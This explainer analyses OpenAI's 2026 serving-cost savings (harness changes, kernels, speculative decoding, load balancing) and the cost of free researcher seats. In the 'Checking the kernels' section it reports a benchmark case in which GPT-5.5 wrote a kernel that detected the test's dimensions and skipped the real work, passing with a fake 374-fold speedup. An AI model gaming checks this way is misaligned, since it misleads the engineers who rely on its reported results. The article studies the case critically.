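The improvement also came before GPT-5.6. Yu and Nathan had reported the 40% figure in April, when Codex was sending most of its requests this way. OpenAI started speeding up this part of its system around November 2025, as it prepared to release GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. The work did not begin as a response to customers' token bills, the motive Hiner gave for OpenAI's optimisations. Spark was designed to write 1,000 tokens per second, while OpenAI's earlier flagship models wrote about 65. At the old speed,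 a 500-token step took almost eight seconds, so users would hardly notice one more second of delay on the server. At 1,000 tokens per second, the same step takes half a second, so that delay would be most of the wait.

OpenAI also checked its servers' processors and found that machines of nominally the same type contained different ones. The older processors used about twice as much processing capacity for the same work. Moving requests to newer processors improved the time to first token, the delay before the model begins to respond, by 20%. This probably also saves money, but only a little, because the GPUs that run the models are much more expensive than the ordinary processors that handle requests.

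### The ARC-AGI-3 test

OpenAI's most striking harness result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by experimenting. The score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was only 7.8%. OpenAI investigated and found two problems with the official harness, which it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, including what Sol had observed early in the game.

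OpenAI built its own version of the harness, which kept the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one-sixth as many output tokens. Sol spent less time reasoning before each move because it no longer had to start over.

The company that did this custom run had an interest in the result and used games that anyone can play online, so the 38.3% is not comparable with official scores. But The Decoder reported that François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, considered the two settings legitimate because they were general-purpose features available to every developer. He objected only to harnesses designed for the benchmark.

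ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison on GPT-6 Astra, using games that are not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra on max reasoning scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 98.6% for about $17,000, a third less. Astra's best score, 99.9%, came at a lower reasoning setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the two features reduced total tokens by 49%, so the large saving also appears in a test that OpenAI didn't run.

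The test measures how many tokens a poorly matched harness wastes. It doesn't show that OpenAI's own agents became six times cheaper, because ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings. Researchers with free accounts would not have used the poorly matched harness.

### What other companies measured

OpenAI hasn't said how much its harness work saved overall, and it is unclear how much of the saving was new in July. By January, Codex already had its append-only history, and OpenAI had found the problem with the order of Codex's tools. OpenAI hasn't said when it introduced deferred discovery or the limit on tool output.

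Cursor, which sells a competing coding agent, made similar changes. Yee's *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* reported in September 2026 that these changes had cut users' token costs by 7% with no loss of quality. Cursor removed about two-thirds of its standard instructions, many of which newer models no longer needed. It deferred most of its built-in tools, which cut the tokens used to describe them by 60%, and it marked the stable parts of the prompt so that OpenAI could cache them separately. Cursor has an interest in appearing cheap, so the modest result is more believable than a large one would be. Such large cuts to the fixed part of the prompt probably saved only 7% because most of that part was already cached, and the cuts didn't reduce the cost of the conversation or the model's output.

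Differences between whole harnesses can be much larger. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, described a study in which researchers at Shandong University ran the same models in three harnesses on almost 500 programming tasks. The cost per task varied by up to a factor of three, but the most elaborate harness and the simplest solved about the same share of the tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that one harness used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Neither result establishes how Codex compares, since the Shandong study didn't include it and the 40-fold difference is an extreme case.

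Unreal Labs, a company looking for customers for its own agents, tested Codex. It claims that its harness, Unreal Agent, costs up to 40% less to use than Codex. Unreal Agent runs slow tools in the background, so the model doesn't make requests just to check whether they have finished. The table shows the total cost of each test with GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Codex | Unreal Agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
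| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | $2,350 | $1,428 | 39% |
| SWE-Atlas Codebase QnA | $1,303 | $936 | 28% |
| Agents' Last Exam | $292 | $217 | 26% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | $1,633 | $1,367 | 16% |

The 40% saving is the largest of the four and the least certain, because Unreal Labs took Codex's cost on Terminal-Bench from a public leaderboard instead of running the test itself. The other three savings range from 16% to 28%. The two harnesses succeeded about equally often, with Unreal Agent slightly ahead on three tests and level on Terminal-Bench. If these results are right, Codex still cost a good deal more than it needed to in September, two months after OpenAI described its improvements.

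Unreal Labs also tested Pi, a minimalist harness, which allows a rough comparison with the period before July. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reported that Databricks, a data company, had measured GPT-5.5 at 1,235,000 tokens per task in Codex and 665,000 in Pi. In Unreal Labs' tests, Codex read almost the same number of tokens as Pi on DeepSWE and about a third more on SWE-Atlas and Agents' Last Exam. Codex may have become more efficient between the two sets of tests, though the two companies used different models and tasks.

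## Getting more tokens from the same hardware

The changes to the harness reduce how much text a model has to process. OpenAI's other savings come from its servers, where it found ways to process the same text with less hardware. These savings apply to every request, including those from researchers with free seats.

In its engineering post, OpenAI described four ways to get more tokens from the same hardware. It gave figures for faster kernels and better speculative decoding, but not for load balancing or for server settings tuned to each kind of work.

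### Load balancing

OpenAI runs many copies of each model and has to choose one to handle each request. If it chooses badly, some machines sit idle while requests queue at others.

It first routes a request to a group of machines, called a cluster, based on the user's location, spare capacity and chip type. Within the cluster, it then picks a copy of the model based on how busy each copy is, how long the prompt is and whether a copy already holds the KV cache for that conversation. Finally, it divides the work among the chips that run that copy, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip.

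Agents make the second stage difficult. If a request goes to a copy without the cache, the model has to process the whole conversation again, just as it does after a change near the top of the prompt. But if OpenAI always sent requests to the copy with the cache, a few machines could be overloaded while others were idle.

At the last stage, all the chips generally have to finish one step before any can start the next, so the slowest chip determines how long each step takes. Suppose eight chips share a step, and seven finish in 10 milliseconds while the eighth takes 15. If OpenAI spread the same work evenly, all eight would finish in about 10.6 milliseconds, making the step 29% shorter.

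OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for imbalances in its real traffic, test new routing strategies and keep adjusting the rules. The company wrote that these improvements alone "dramatically reduced the cost of serving our models". It gave no number, so it is unclear whether load balancing saved more than the kernels did.

### Rewriting the kernels

To predict a token, a model does a long series of mathematical operations, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. A kernel performs one or more of these operations on a GPU. A badly designed kernel can leave the GPU idle even if the arithmetic is fast. For example, one kernel might write its result to memory, and the next might immediately read it back. A programmer can often combine the two kernels so that the result never leaves the chip.

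Sol looked for work that OpenAI's servers could do in advance, skip or do in parallel. It then rewrote the kernels in Triton and Gluon, two open-source GPU programming languages that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in both. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, noted that Triton's creator, Philippe Tillet, co-wrote OpenAI's post with four others. OpenAI released the first full version of Triton in 2021 to help people without specialist training write GPU code that runs nearly as fast as an expert's.

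According to the engineering post, this work and Sol's other kernel improvements "reduced end-to-end serving costs by 20%". "End-to-end" suggests that the figure covers the whole cost of serving a model, not just the kernels' share. If each token costs 20% less, the same budget buys 25% more tokens. In its pricing announcement the next day, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that the kernel work had "helped reduce" the cost by 20%, so other changes may also have contributed. OpenAI doesn't say in either post what the 20% is measured against.

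(This is separate from the 20% improvement in time to first token that came from newer processors.)

### How well models write kernels

A saving of 20% is surprisingly large compared with what outside researchers have found. The saving from a faster kernel depends on how much of the total running time it accounts for:

overall saving = share of running time × (1 − 1/speedup)

If a kernel takes 10% of the time and a programmer makes it twice as fast, the overall saving is only 5%.

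In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured these shares on two openly available language models. While answering prompts, the models spent about 80–86% of the time on operations for which programmers had already written excellent kernels. They spent only 9–17% on operations where the researchers expected a new kernel to help much.

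They also had GPT-5.6 write Triton kernels for 56 standard problems. It solved 91% of them, and 22 of its kernels were faster than the best existing version, with a median speedup of 1.235 times. From these results, they estimated such kernels would cut a language model's total running time by only 1.3–2.5%.

Even if the easier operations had taken no time, the saving would have been at most 17%. OpenAI therefore probably got its 20% partly by speeding up the large multiplications themselves, or by removing delays between kernels. It may also have had more to gain, because it was serving a new model with its own kernels, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that programmers have had years to optimise for. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt the 20% figure but doesn't contradict it.

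GPT-5.6 also had fewer chances to test and revise its work on the 56 problems than Sol had in Codex. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a set-up closer to OpenAI's. It gave AI agents 26 kernel-writing tasks based on software for training and running AI models. The agents could compile their code, measure its speed and try again, for up to 350 turns. The three strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved an average speedup of 1.69 times.

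The researchers then repeated the tasks with written advice drawn from human-designed kernels. The advice explained how to restructure the calculation, where to keep the data and which features of the chip to use, but included no code. The average speedup rose to 2.49 times.

In one task, the obvious method updates a table of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers five times. The advice was to combine several updates using smaller square tables and apply the result to the large table only twice. An agent that misses this idea can spend all its turns improving a slower method.

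Ideas from experts made the kernels almost 50% faster, even though the models wrote all the code. OpenAI hasn't said how much similar advice its engineers gave Sol.

### Checking the kernels

A kernel can also be fast because it skips some of the work. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.5 had to write a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces every negative number with zero. The test happened to contain no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the test's dimensions and returned the input unchanged. The kernel passed, with an apparent speedup of 374 times.

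Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, added tests with negative, very large and very small numbers, and compared the kernels with a faster standard setting that most users would choose. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, so its kernels were on average slower than the software they were supposed to replace. More than a quarter of its correct kernels also needed more memory, which would leave less for KV caches on OpenAI's servers.

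Those tests gave the model five separate attempts at each problem but didn't let it revise any of them, so they probably understate what Sol could do in Codex. But they show that OpenAI needed a reliable way to check Sol's kernels.

Checking is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In a common GPU number format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because the format can't store so many digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Optimised kernels often reorder calculations, so even a correct one can give slightly different results from the original.

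The usual solution is to accept small differences, but Agarwal and colleagues found that this can let badly wrong kernels pass. In one standard test, all the correct answers were so close to zero that a kernel could pass by returning only zeros. One kernel in their results filled in only 0.3% of its output, passed, and received credit for a 283-fold speedup.

OpenAI wrote that it had invested heavily in verification and named one tool, FpSan (Floating-Point Sanitizer). In cp4space's *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*, one of the tool's developers explains how it avoids the rounding problem. FpSan replaces the kernel's ordinary numbers with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Whole numbers need no rounding, so the order of addition no longer matters.

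An engineer runs the original and new kernels in this mode and compares the results. If the kernels are mathematically equivalent, the results should match exactly, so even a tiny difference indicates a mistake. For kernels that use exponentials, as those in language models do, this guarantee depends on Schanuel's conjecture in number theory, which mathematicians generally believe.

According to Triton's official documentation, *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)*, the tool doesn't test how a kernel rounds numbers or handles infinities. It also can't replace a check for race conditions, errors that occur when parts of a program run in an unexpected order. Engineers still need ordinary tests for all three. OpenAI did not describe its other checks or say how many of Sol's kernels failed them.

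Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues built a program that offers a stronger guarantee by formally verifying that two kernels are equivalent, and they have used it on kernels written by AI (*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*). OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses formal verification.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the time chips spend waiting for data from memory while a model writes. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt.

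If the draft model guesses four tokens and the main model accepts the first three, the pass produces those three tokens and a replacement for the fourth. If the first guess is wrong, the pass still produces one token, so the main model never needs more passes than it would without the draft model. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives the example of a 38-token sentence that a model wrote in nine passes.

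Leviathan and colleagues proved that their method generates text with the same probabilities as the main model would alone, so the answers don't get worse. Suppose the draft model gives "Paris" a probability of 80% and the main model gives it 60%. When the draft model proposes "Paris", the system accepts it three-quarters of the time, which brings its probability down to 60%. After a rejection, the system chooses among the words to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the main model did. If OpenAI uses this rule, a better draft model saves money without changing the quality of what researchers get.

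The benefit depends on how often the main model accepts a guess. If *a* is the acceptance rate and *k* is the number of tokens the draft model guesses at a time, the average result is:

tokens per main-model pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

This is the same as 1 + a + a² + … + a^k, because each pass produces at least one token, a second if the first guess is accepted, a third if the first two are, and so on. The formula assumes that every guess has the same chance of being accepted, which is only roughly true.

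With four guesses, each pass produces an average of 2.77 tokens at an acceptance rate of 0.70 and 3.20 at about 0.775, which is 15% more. A fairly small improvement in the draft model's guesses could therefore explain OpenAI's figure. OpenAI hasn't published its acceptance rate or how many tokens its draft model guesses at a time.

The draft model also takes time to run. If each draft-model pass takes a fraction *c* of the time of a main-model pass, the speedup is the number of tokens per main-model pass divided by 1 + *kc*. When *c* is 0.05, the speedup in the first case falls from 2.77 to 2.31. If OpenAI had raised the acceptance rate to 0.775 by using a larger draft model, and *c* had risen to 0.08, the gain would have been about 5% instead of 15%.

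Leviathan and colleagues saw this effect when they tried different draft models on a translation task. The main model accepted 82% of the guesses from the largest draft model and 75% of those from the smallest. But the smallest was so much quicker that it made translation 3.4 times as fast, compared with 1.7 times for the largest.

OpenAI could also have reached 15% by making the draft model faster. In the example above, a draft model with the same acceptance rate would need to run in about a fifth of the time. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features, so it may have improved both the draft model's accuracy and its speed.

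Speculative decoding increases the amount of arithmetic, although Engineering Leadership wrote that it "heavily reduces the overall computation needed". The main model processes every guess, including those it rejects. At an acceptance rate of 0.70, it processes five tokens to produce 2.77, which is about 80% more work per token produced. The technique saves time only because the chips have spare arithmetic capacity.

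Speculative decoding uses spare computing capacity, and a busy server has less of it. Leviathan and colleagues measured their speedups while serving one request at a time, but OpenAI processes many together, which keeps the chips busier. OpenAI's total benefit from the technique may therefore be smaller. The 15% is only the gain from improving a draft model that OpenAI already had.

### Settings for each kind of work

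OpenAI also has to decide how to set up each server, and the best settings depend on what users are doing. The settings it named are batching, sharding and management of the KV cache.

Batching means processing several users' requests in the same pass. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory in every pass, so a larger batch spreads that work across more users. But each user may wait longer for the next token, and every conversation in the batch needs memory for its KV cache.

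Agents take up a lot of that room. For example, a server that can hold 2 million tokens of KV cache could batch 400 chats of 5,000 tokens each, but only 20 agent sessions of 100,000 tokens each.

Sharding means splitting a model across several chips. With more chips, each does less work and there is more memory for caches, but the chips spend more time exchanging data. OpenAI must also decide how much memory to reserve for cached text and how long to keep that text. The reserved memory is very valuable when an agent sends the same long prompt every few seconds, but largely wasted when most prompts are new.

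These choices affect one another, so the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Six settings with ten options each give a million combinations. OpenAI wrote that its engineers had previously relied on broad rules of thumb, so many servers ran with settings that were acceptable for most work but rarely ideal. Sol analysed the real workloads, proposed settings for each and tested them.

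OpenAI gave no figure for this work. It could particularly help in serving users whose habits differ from the average, such as academics who paste in long papers, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it tunes any servers for them.

### What the two figures add up to

OpenAI didn't publish a total, a baseline or a dollar amount for its serving improvements, so one can only estimate the total by combining the two percentages under different assumptions.

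If the savings are independent and both apply to the whole bill, the cost per token falls by about 30%, to 0.8/1.15 of what it was. The same hardware could then produce about 44% more tokens.

The second assumption is doubtful, because speculative decoding speeds up only output generation. In the earlier example of Codex fixing a bug, output made up 37.5% of the price at Sol's launch rates. If OpenAI's costs split the same way, a 15% gain in token generation reduces the total cost by only about 5%. Together with the kernels, that saves about 24%. If OpenAI's "end-to-end" 20% already includes some of the benefit of the new draft model, the combined saving is smaller.

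A saving of 20–30% is therefore a reasonable estimate for the two measures together. Load balancing and the tuned settings would add to it, perhaps substantially. If a researcher used as many tokens as before, the cost of a free seat would fall by the same percentage, but the saving in dollars would depend on how many tokens that researcher used.

The Next Web credited the 15% to the kernels and left out the 20%. A reader who relied on it would conclude that the cost per token had fallen by about 13%, less than half of what the two figures together could imply. Hiner's interview, The Next Web's other source on the savings, contains neither number.

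The Next Web also shortened "token-generation efficiency" to "token efficiency", which could suggest that a task needs fewer tokens. The 15% is a gain in how many tokens OpenAI's hardware can produce, regardless of how many a task needs.

OpenAI's next serving figures were about speed. On 30 July it introduced a Fast mode that runs Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version that runs on Cerebras chips and writes up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. These speeds don't show that tokens became cheaper to produce, because customers pay more for Fast mode and a faster chip can cost more to run.

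### How much Sol did by itself

The Next Web called Sol's role in reducing its own running costs the "neatest detail" of the story, but the extent of that role varied by task. For load balancing and server settings, OpenAI wrote that Sol "helps us" analyse traffic and that "we were able to" test new configurations with it, which suggests that engineers and the model worked together. OpenAI described Sol as more independent in the other two measures. It wrote that Sol "autonomously rewrote and optimized" the kernels and that, while training the draft model, Sol stepped in without being asked when hardware failed or the training became unstable.

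The next day, OpenAI twice added that all this happened "within a human-led process". It didn't explain what the people did. They might have read every kernel before it went into use, or only chosen the goals and looked at the test results. QbitAI wrote that people still decide what Sol should optimise, which tools it may use and whether its code goes into production. That is plausible, but OpenAI didn't describe this in its engineering post.

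How quickly further savings might follow depends partly on how Sol's kernels are checked. If engineers have to examine each one, their time limits how many Sol can contribute, but if automated tests are enough, the main limit is computing power. OpenAI expects improvement to speed up as its models become more capable. However, the safety assessment it released with the model concluded that no GPT-5.6 model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which suggests that Sol was still some way from improving itself without help.

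Sol's hundreds of experiments and repeated training runs used chips that could otherwise have served customers, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it subtracted their cost from the savings. QbitAI reported OpenAI figures showing that the share of research computing power spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and that the company's internal agents were using about 22 times as many tokens. Only some of this use was for making its servers more efficient. With about a billion users, OpenAI would probably recover the cost of a better kernel quickly, since it pays for the experiments once and saves on every request afterwards.

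## What a free Pro-level seat is worth and what it costs

The list value of a free seat is what a customer would pay for the same subscription, about $200 a month based on the comparison OpenAI gave Axios. The serving cost depends on how much a researcher uses the seat, and could range from a few dollars to several thousand dollars a month. The opportunity cost is what OpenAI could have earned by selling the subscription, or the computing power behind it, to someone else.

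### What the paid plans include

Before the programme began, OpenAI sold Plus for $20 a month and two variants of Pro for $100 and $200. According to Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users*, the $100 variant allowed five times as much use as Plus and the $200 variant 20 times as much. The two variants were otherwise the same. The $200 variant therefore allowed twice as much use per dollar as Plus.

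OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6 Pro, the current Pro model, for both variants and for business customers, but not for Plus. A scientist who wanted the Pro model but didn't need the highest limits could have bought it for $100, so for that person the free seat replaced a subscription at half the price OpenAI quoted.

The price also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computing. When OpenAI introduced the $100 variant, it temporarily doubled the plan's Codex limit, to ten times that of Plus. It later closed the $200 variant to new subscribers and then reopened it, as OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* shows. It also added a $500 plan with faster models. One version of the page gave new $200 subscribers a lower allowance than existing ones, while another gives them all the same allowance. OpenAI can make a seat cheaper to provide by lowering its limit, without changing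 its name or price.

### The $240 million calculation

At full size, a year of the programme has this list value:

100,000 seats × $200 × 12 months = $240 million

The first 10,000 seats come to $24 million. 100,000 seats would be worth $120 million at the price of the $100 variant and $24 million at the price of Plus.

The $240 million is close to the "more than $250 million" that OpenAI committed to outside research through 2027, but OpenAI probably didn't value the seats at list price. The commitment also includes $50 million for NextGenAI, which would bring the total to $290 million before counting anything for the work with the Department of Energy. If the total were that high, OpenAI would probably have announced a figure larger than $250 million.

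The seats might still fit within the $250 million at list price, because many of them will start late. Suppose the first 10,000 people each use a full year and the other 90,000 join at an even pace during 2027, averaging six months each by the end of that year. OpenAI would then have provided 660,000 months of access, worth $132 million at $200 a month. That would leave about $68 million of the $250 million for the Department of Energy and anything else.

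OpenAI could instead be counting what the seats cost to run. Subtracting NextGenAI leaves about $200 million, which 100,000 seats would use up in a year if each cost $167 a month. That is possible, though it would leave nothing for the Department of Energy. The near match between $240 million and $250 million therefore doesn't prove how OpenAI counts, and it may be a coincidence.

SiliconANGLE describes NextGenAI as $50 million "worth of artificial intelligence resources", which suggests that OpenAI may have valued at least some of it at the prices customers pay, as companies often do with donated products. If OpenAI valued the seats the same way and researchers use them lightly, the commitment would overstate what OpenAI is spending on them.

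### Why the cost can be far from the price

A subscriber pays the same $200 whether they ask one question or run agents all month. OpenAI's cost depends on how much they use the service, up to a maximum set by the usage limit.

In June 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis bought OpenAI's and Anthropic's subscriptions, ran long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit, and calculated what the same tokens would have cost a developer at list price. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's $200 Pro plan allowed up to $14,000 of use a month. That is 70 times the subscription price and seven times the $2,000 that people had long used as a rule of thumb, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*.

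The $14,000 is a value at list prices, so SemiAnalysis had to assume a margin to work out when a subscription loses money. According to Cuofano's *The Subsidized AGI Economy* (2026), it assumed 75%, meaning that tokens sold for $1 cost OpenAI 25 cents. On that assumption, SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI loses money on Plus and the $100 Pro plan once a subscriber uses more than 11.4% of the limit.

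The table extends this to the $200 plan. The values for the two cheaper plans are calculated from their limits relative to the $200 plan, and they match the 11.4% that SemiAnalysis reported.

| Plan | Value of full use at list price, per month | Cost to OpenAI of full use, at a 75% margin | Share of the limit at which OpenAI breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus, $20 | $700 | $175 | 11.4% |
| Pro, $100 | $3,500 | $875 | 11.4% |
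| Pro, $200 | $14,000 | $3,500 | 5.7% |

Each 1% of the limit on the $200 plan therefore costs OpenAI about $35 a month. If 100,000 researchers all used their full allowance for a year, the programme would cost $4.2 billion. That is very unlikely, because few people could keep agents busy enough to reach the limit every week, but the list price does little to constrain the cost.

The average cost per researcher depends heavily on a few people. Suppose 90 out of 100 researchers use 0.5% of the limit and cost $17.50 a month each, while the other ten use 30% and cost $1,050 each. The average is then about $121 a month, and the ten heavy users account for 87% of the total. With 20 heavy users instead of ten, the average would rise to $224, more than the list price, although the typical researcher would still cost only $17.50.

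It is hard to predict whether free seats would be used more or less than paid ones. People who pay $200 a month presumably expect to use the plan a lot, while a free account also attracts people who are merely curious, though the application requirements probably discouraged some of them.

These estimates have two main weaknesses. First, the 75% margin is an assumption. At a 50% margin, the cost of full use would double to $7,000, and OpenAI would break even at less than 3% of the limit. Second, SemiAnalysis ran its test before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. In hamy.xyz's *How Much OpenCode + GPT 5.6 Usage Do You Get*, a programmer reports using 75% of a weekly limit on the $100 plan in three days with GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tokens would have cost $413 at list price, so using the full limit for a month would come to about $2,200. If the $200 plan allowed four times as much, its ceiling would be $8,800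 instead of $14,000, which is still 44 times the subscription price. The usage data come from one person, who used a different harness from OpenAI's.

In January 2025, about a month after the $200-a-month Pro plan went on sale, Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on it because "people use it much more than we expected" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions*). If Altman meant the cost of running the models, the average subscriber, and not just a few extreme users, was costing OpenAI more than $200 a month. Models, prices and limits have all changed since, so the remark is poor evidence of what a seat costs now.

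### What OpenAI spends on running its models

OpenAI's spending on inference provides another way to estimate the cost of a seat. The company spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025, $4.5 billion of it on paying users and $3.9 billion on free users, according to *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts* (Muppidi, 2026). OpenAI forecast that it would spend $14.1 billion in 2026, about two-thirds of it on paying users.

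Muppidi also reported that ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users, about 5% of whom paid. That is roughly 45 million people, so OpenAI spent about $8 a month on each paying user in 2025. The 2026 forecast would raise this to about $17 if the number of paying users stayed the same. These estimates are rough because they include the cost of serving developers who pay by the token, which overstates the cost per subscriber, and because most subscribers have cheaper plans than Pro. Still, a researcher who used a free seat about as much as an ordinary customer would probably cost OpenAI about $10 to $20 a month.

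OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after paying to run the models for paying users, gives a higher estimate. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) puts it at 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024. If Pro had the same margin as the average across OpenAI's paid products, each subscriber would cost OpenAI $60 a month, or 30% of $200. Pro's margin is probably lower, because it attracts the heaviest users and offers twice as much use per dollar as Plus.

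The 70% compute margin also excludes the cost of serving users who don't pay. OpenAI's gross margin includes that cost. It was 33% in 2025 and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, 39% in the first quarter of 2026. Free access for the researchers would lower the gross margin slightly, because it adds costs without adding revenue. It wouldn't affect the compute margin if OpenAI counts the researchers as nonpaying users.

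It isn't certain where OpenAI would record the cost of the researchers' seats in its accounts. Its audited accounts for 2025 show a $7.5 billion cost of revenue, according to Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. That is $900 million less than OpenAI reportedly spent on inference, so it must have recorded some of the inference elsewhere. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, suggested that OpenAI counts at least some of the cost of serving free users as sales and marketing, since free access is its main form of advertising. Sales and marketing came to $5.73 billion in 2025. OpenAI could therefore record a few hundred dollars of marketing expense for a seat that it presents publicly as a $2,400-a-year contribution to science.

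### What a 20% cut saves

OpenAI doesn't publish its cost per seat, so the table below uses three illustrative monthly costs. Ten dollars is close to what OpenAI spends on an average paying user. Fifty dollars is a little below the $60 that a 70% compute margin on a $200 Pro subscription would imply. Two hundred dollars equals the revenue from a Pro subscription.

If a seat costs OpenAI $50 a month after a 20% cut, it cost $62.50 before. OpenAI would save $12.50 a month on each of 100,000 seats for 12 months. This assumes that researchers use the same number of tokens with or without the cut.

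| Monthly cost of a seat before the cut | Monthly cost after the cut | Yearly cost of 100,000 seats after the cut | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | $10 | $12 million | $3 million |
| $62.50 | $50 | $60 million | $15 million |
| $250 | $200 | $240 million | $60 million |

For the first 10,000 seats, the savings are a tenth as large, between $300,000 and $6 million a year. If faster kernels and better speculative decoding together cut the cost by 30%, the top of the range estimated earlier, the savings on 100,000 seats would be about $5 million, $26 million and $103 million.

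The range is wide because the cost depends much more on how heavily researchers use their seats than on the efficiency gain. Moving from the first row to the second multiplies the programme's cost by five, whereas the kernel work reduces it by a fifth. Setting the usage limit would do more to control the cost than any engineering improvement for which OpenAI has published a figure.

### Revenue and computing power given up

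OpenAI loses subscription revenue only from researchers who would otherwise have paid. If 5% of the 100,000 would have bought the $200-a-month plan, the most generous available when the programme launched, OpenAI gives up $12 million over a year. If another 20% would have bought Plus, it gives up a further $4.8 million. Both percentages are guesses, but the total would approach $240 million only if nearly everyone in the programme would have bought the $200 plan.

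Probably nowhere near 100,000 academics were about to buy Pro. In early 2025 the $200-a-month plan was bringing in at least $25 million a month, according to The Decoder, which is equivalent to 125,000 subscribers. The free programme would be four-fifths that size and drawn entirely from selected universities, though Pro has presumably grown since then.

Some participants may already have had paid access through their employers. OpenAI sells universities a version of ChatGPT called Edu, and it coordinates the free access through the university's existing Edu workspace. A university might therefore buy fewer Edu accounts, which would further reduce OpenAI's revenue. Any subscriptions that the researchers' colleagues buy after seeing ChatGPT in use would offset that loss.

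The larger cost could be the sales OpenAI loses because its computing power is limited. In November 2025 an OpenAI spokesman said that "demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today", as Fortune (2025) reported. If all of OpenAI's chips are busy, a researcher's request displaces a paying customer's. At a 75% margin, tokens that cost $50 to produce would have sold for $200. Lost sales in the middle row of the table would then be $240 million a year, four times the serving cost. A 20% saving would also be worth more, since OpenAI could sell the capacity it freed.

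OpenAI can also rent more chips, but it may have to pay more for them. In 2025 demand exceeded its forecasts, so it had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Extra requests at busy times may therefore cost more than the average request.

When chips are idle, however, a researcher's free use adds almost nothing to OpenAI's costs, because OpenAI has to pay for the capacity it has committed to buy whether or not customers need it. That commitment was an estimated $665 billion of computing from cloud companies by 2030, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese report on its finances. A researcher might, for example, run a long analysis overnight on rented chips that nobody else is using.

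It is unclear whether capacity was still scarce in July 2026. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% the day after it announced the free seats, which would be strange if it had no room for more requests. But Luna needs little computing power, and capacity for Sol Pro could have been much tighter.

### The programme beside OpenAI's finances

OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, or about $118 million a day. Even if every free seat cost $200 a month to run, the programme's cost for a year would equal about two days of that loss.

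The programme is also small compared with what OpenAI spends on computing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That total includes training new models. A year of 100,000 seats would be about 0.1% of it at $50 a seat per month, and about 0.5% at $200.

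Inference alone is a fairer comparison, because the seats don't require OpenAI to train anything extra. The programme would cost 0.4% of the $14.1 billion forecast for inference in 2026 at $50 a seat, and 1.7% at $200. The real percentages are probably lower, because OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mostly inference, was already $3.5 billion in the first quarter, or $14 billion a year, and its revenue then grew by 75% in six months.

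OpenAI was already planning to spend about $4.8 billion of the $14.1 billion on free users. At $50 a seat, the researchers would increase that $4.8 billion by just over 1%.

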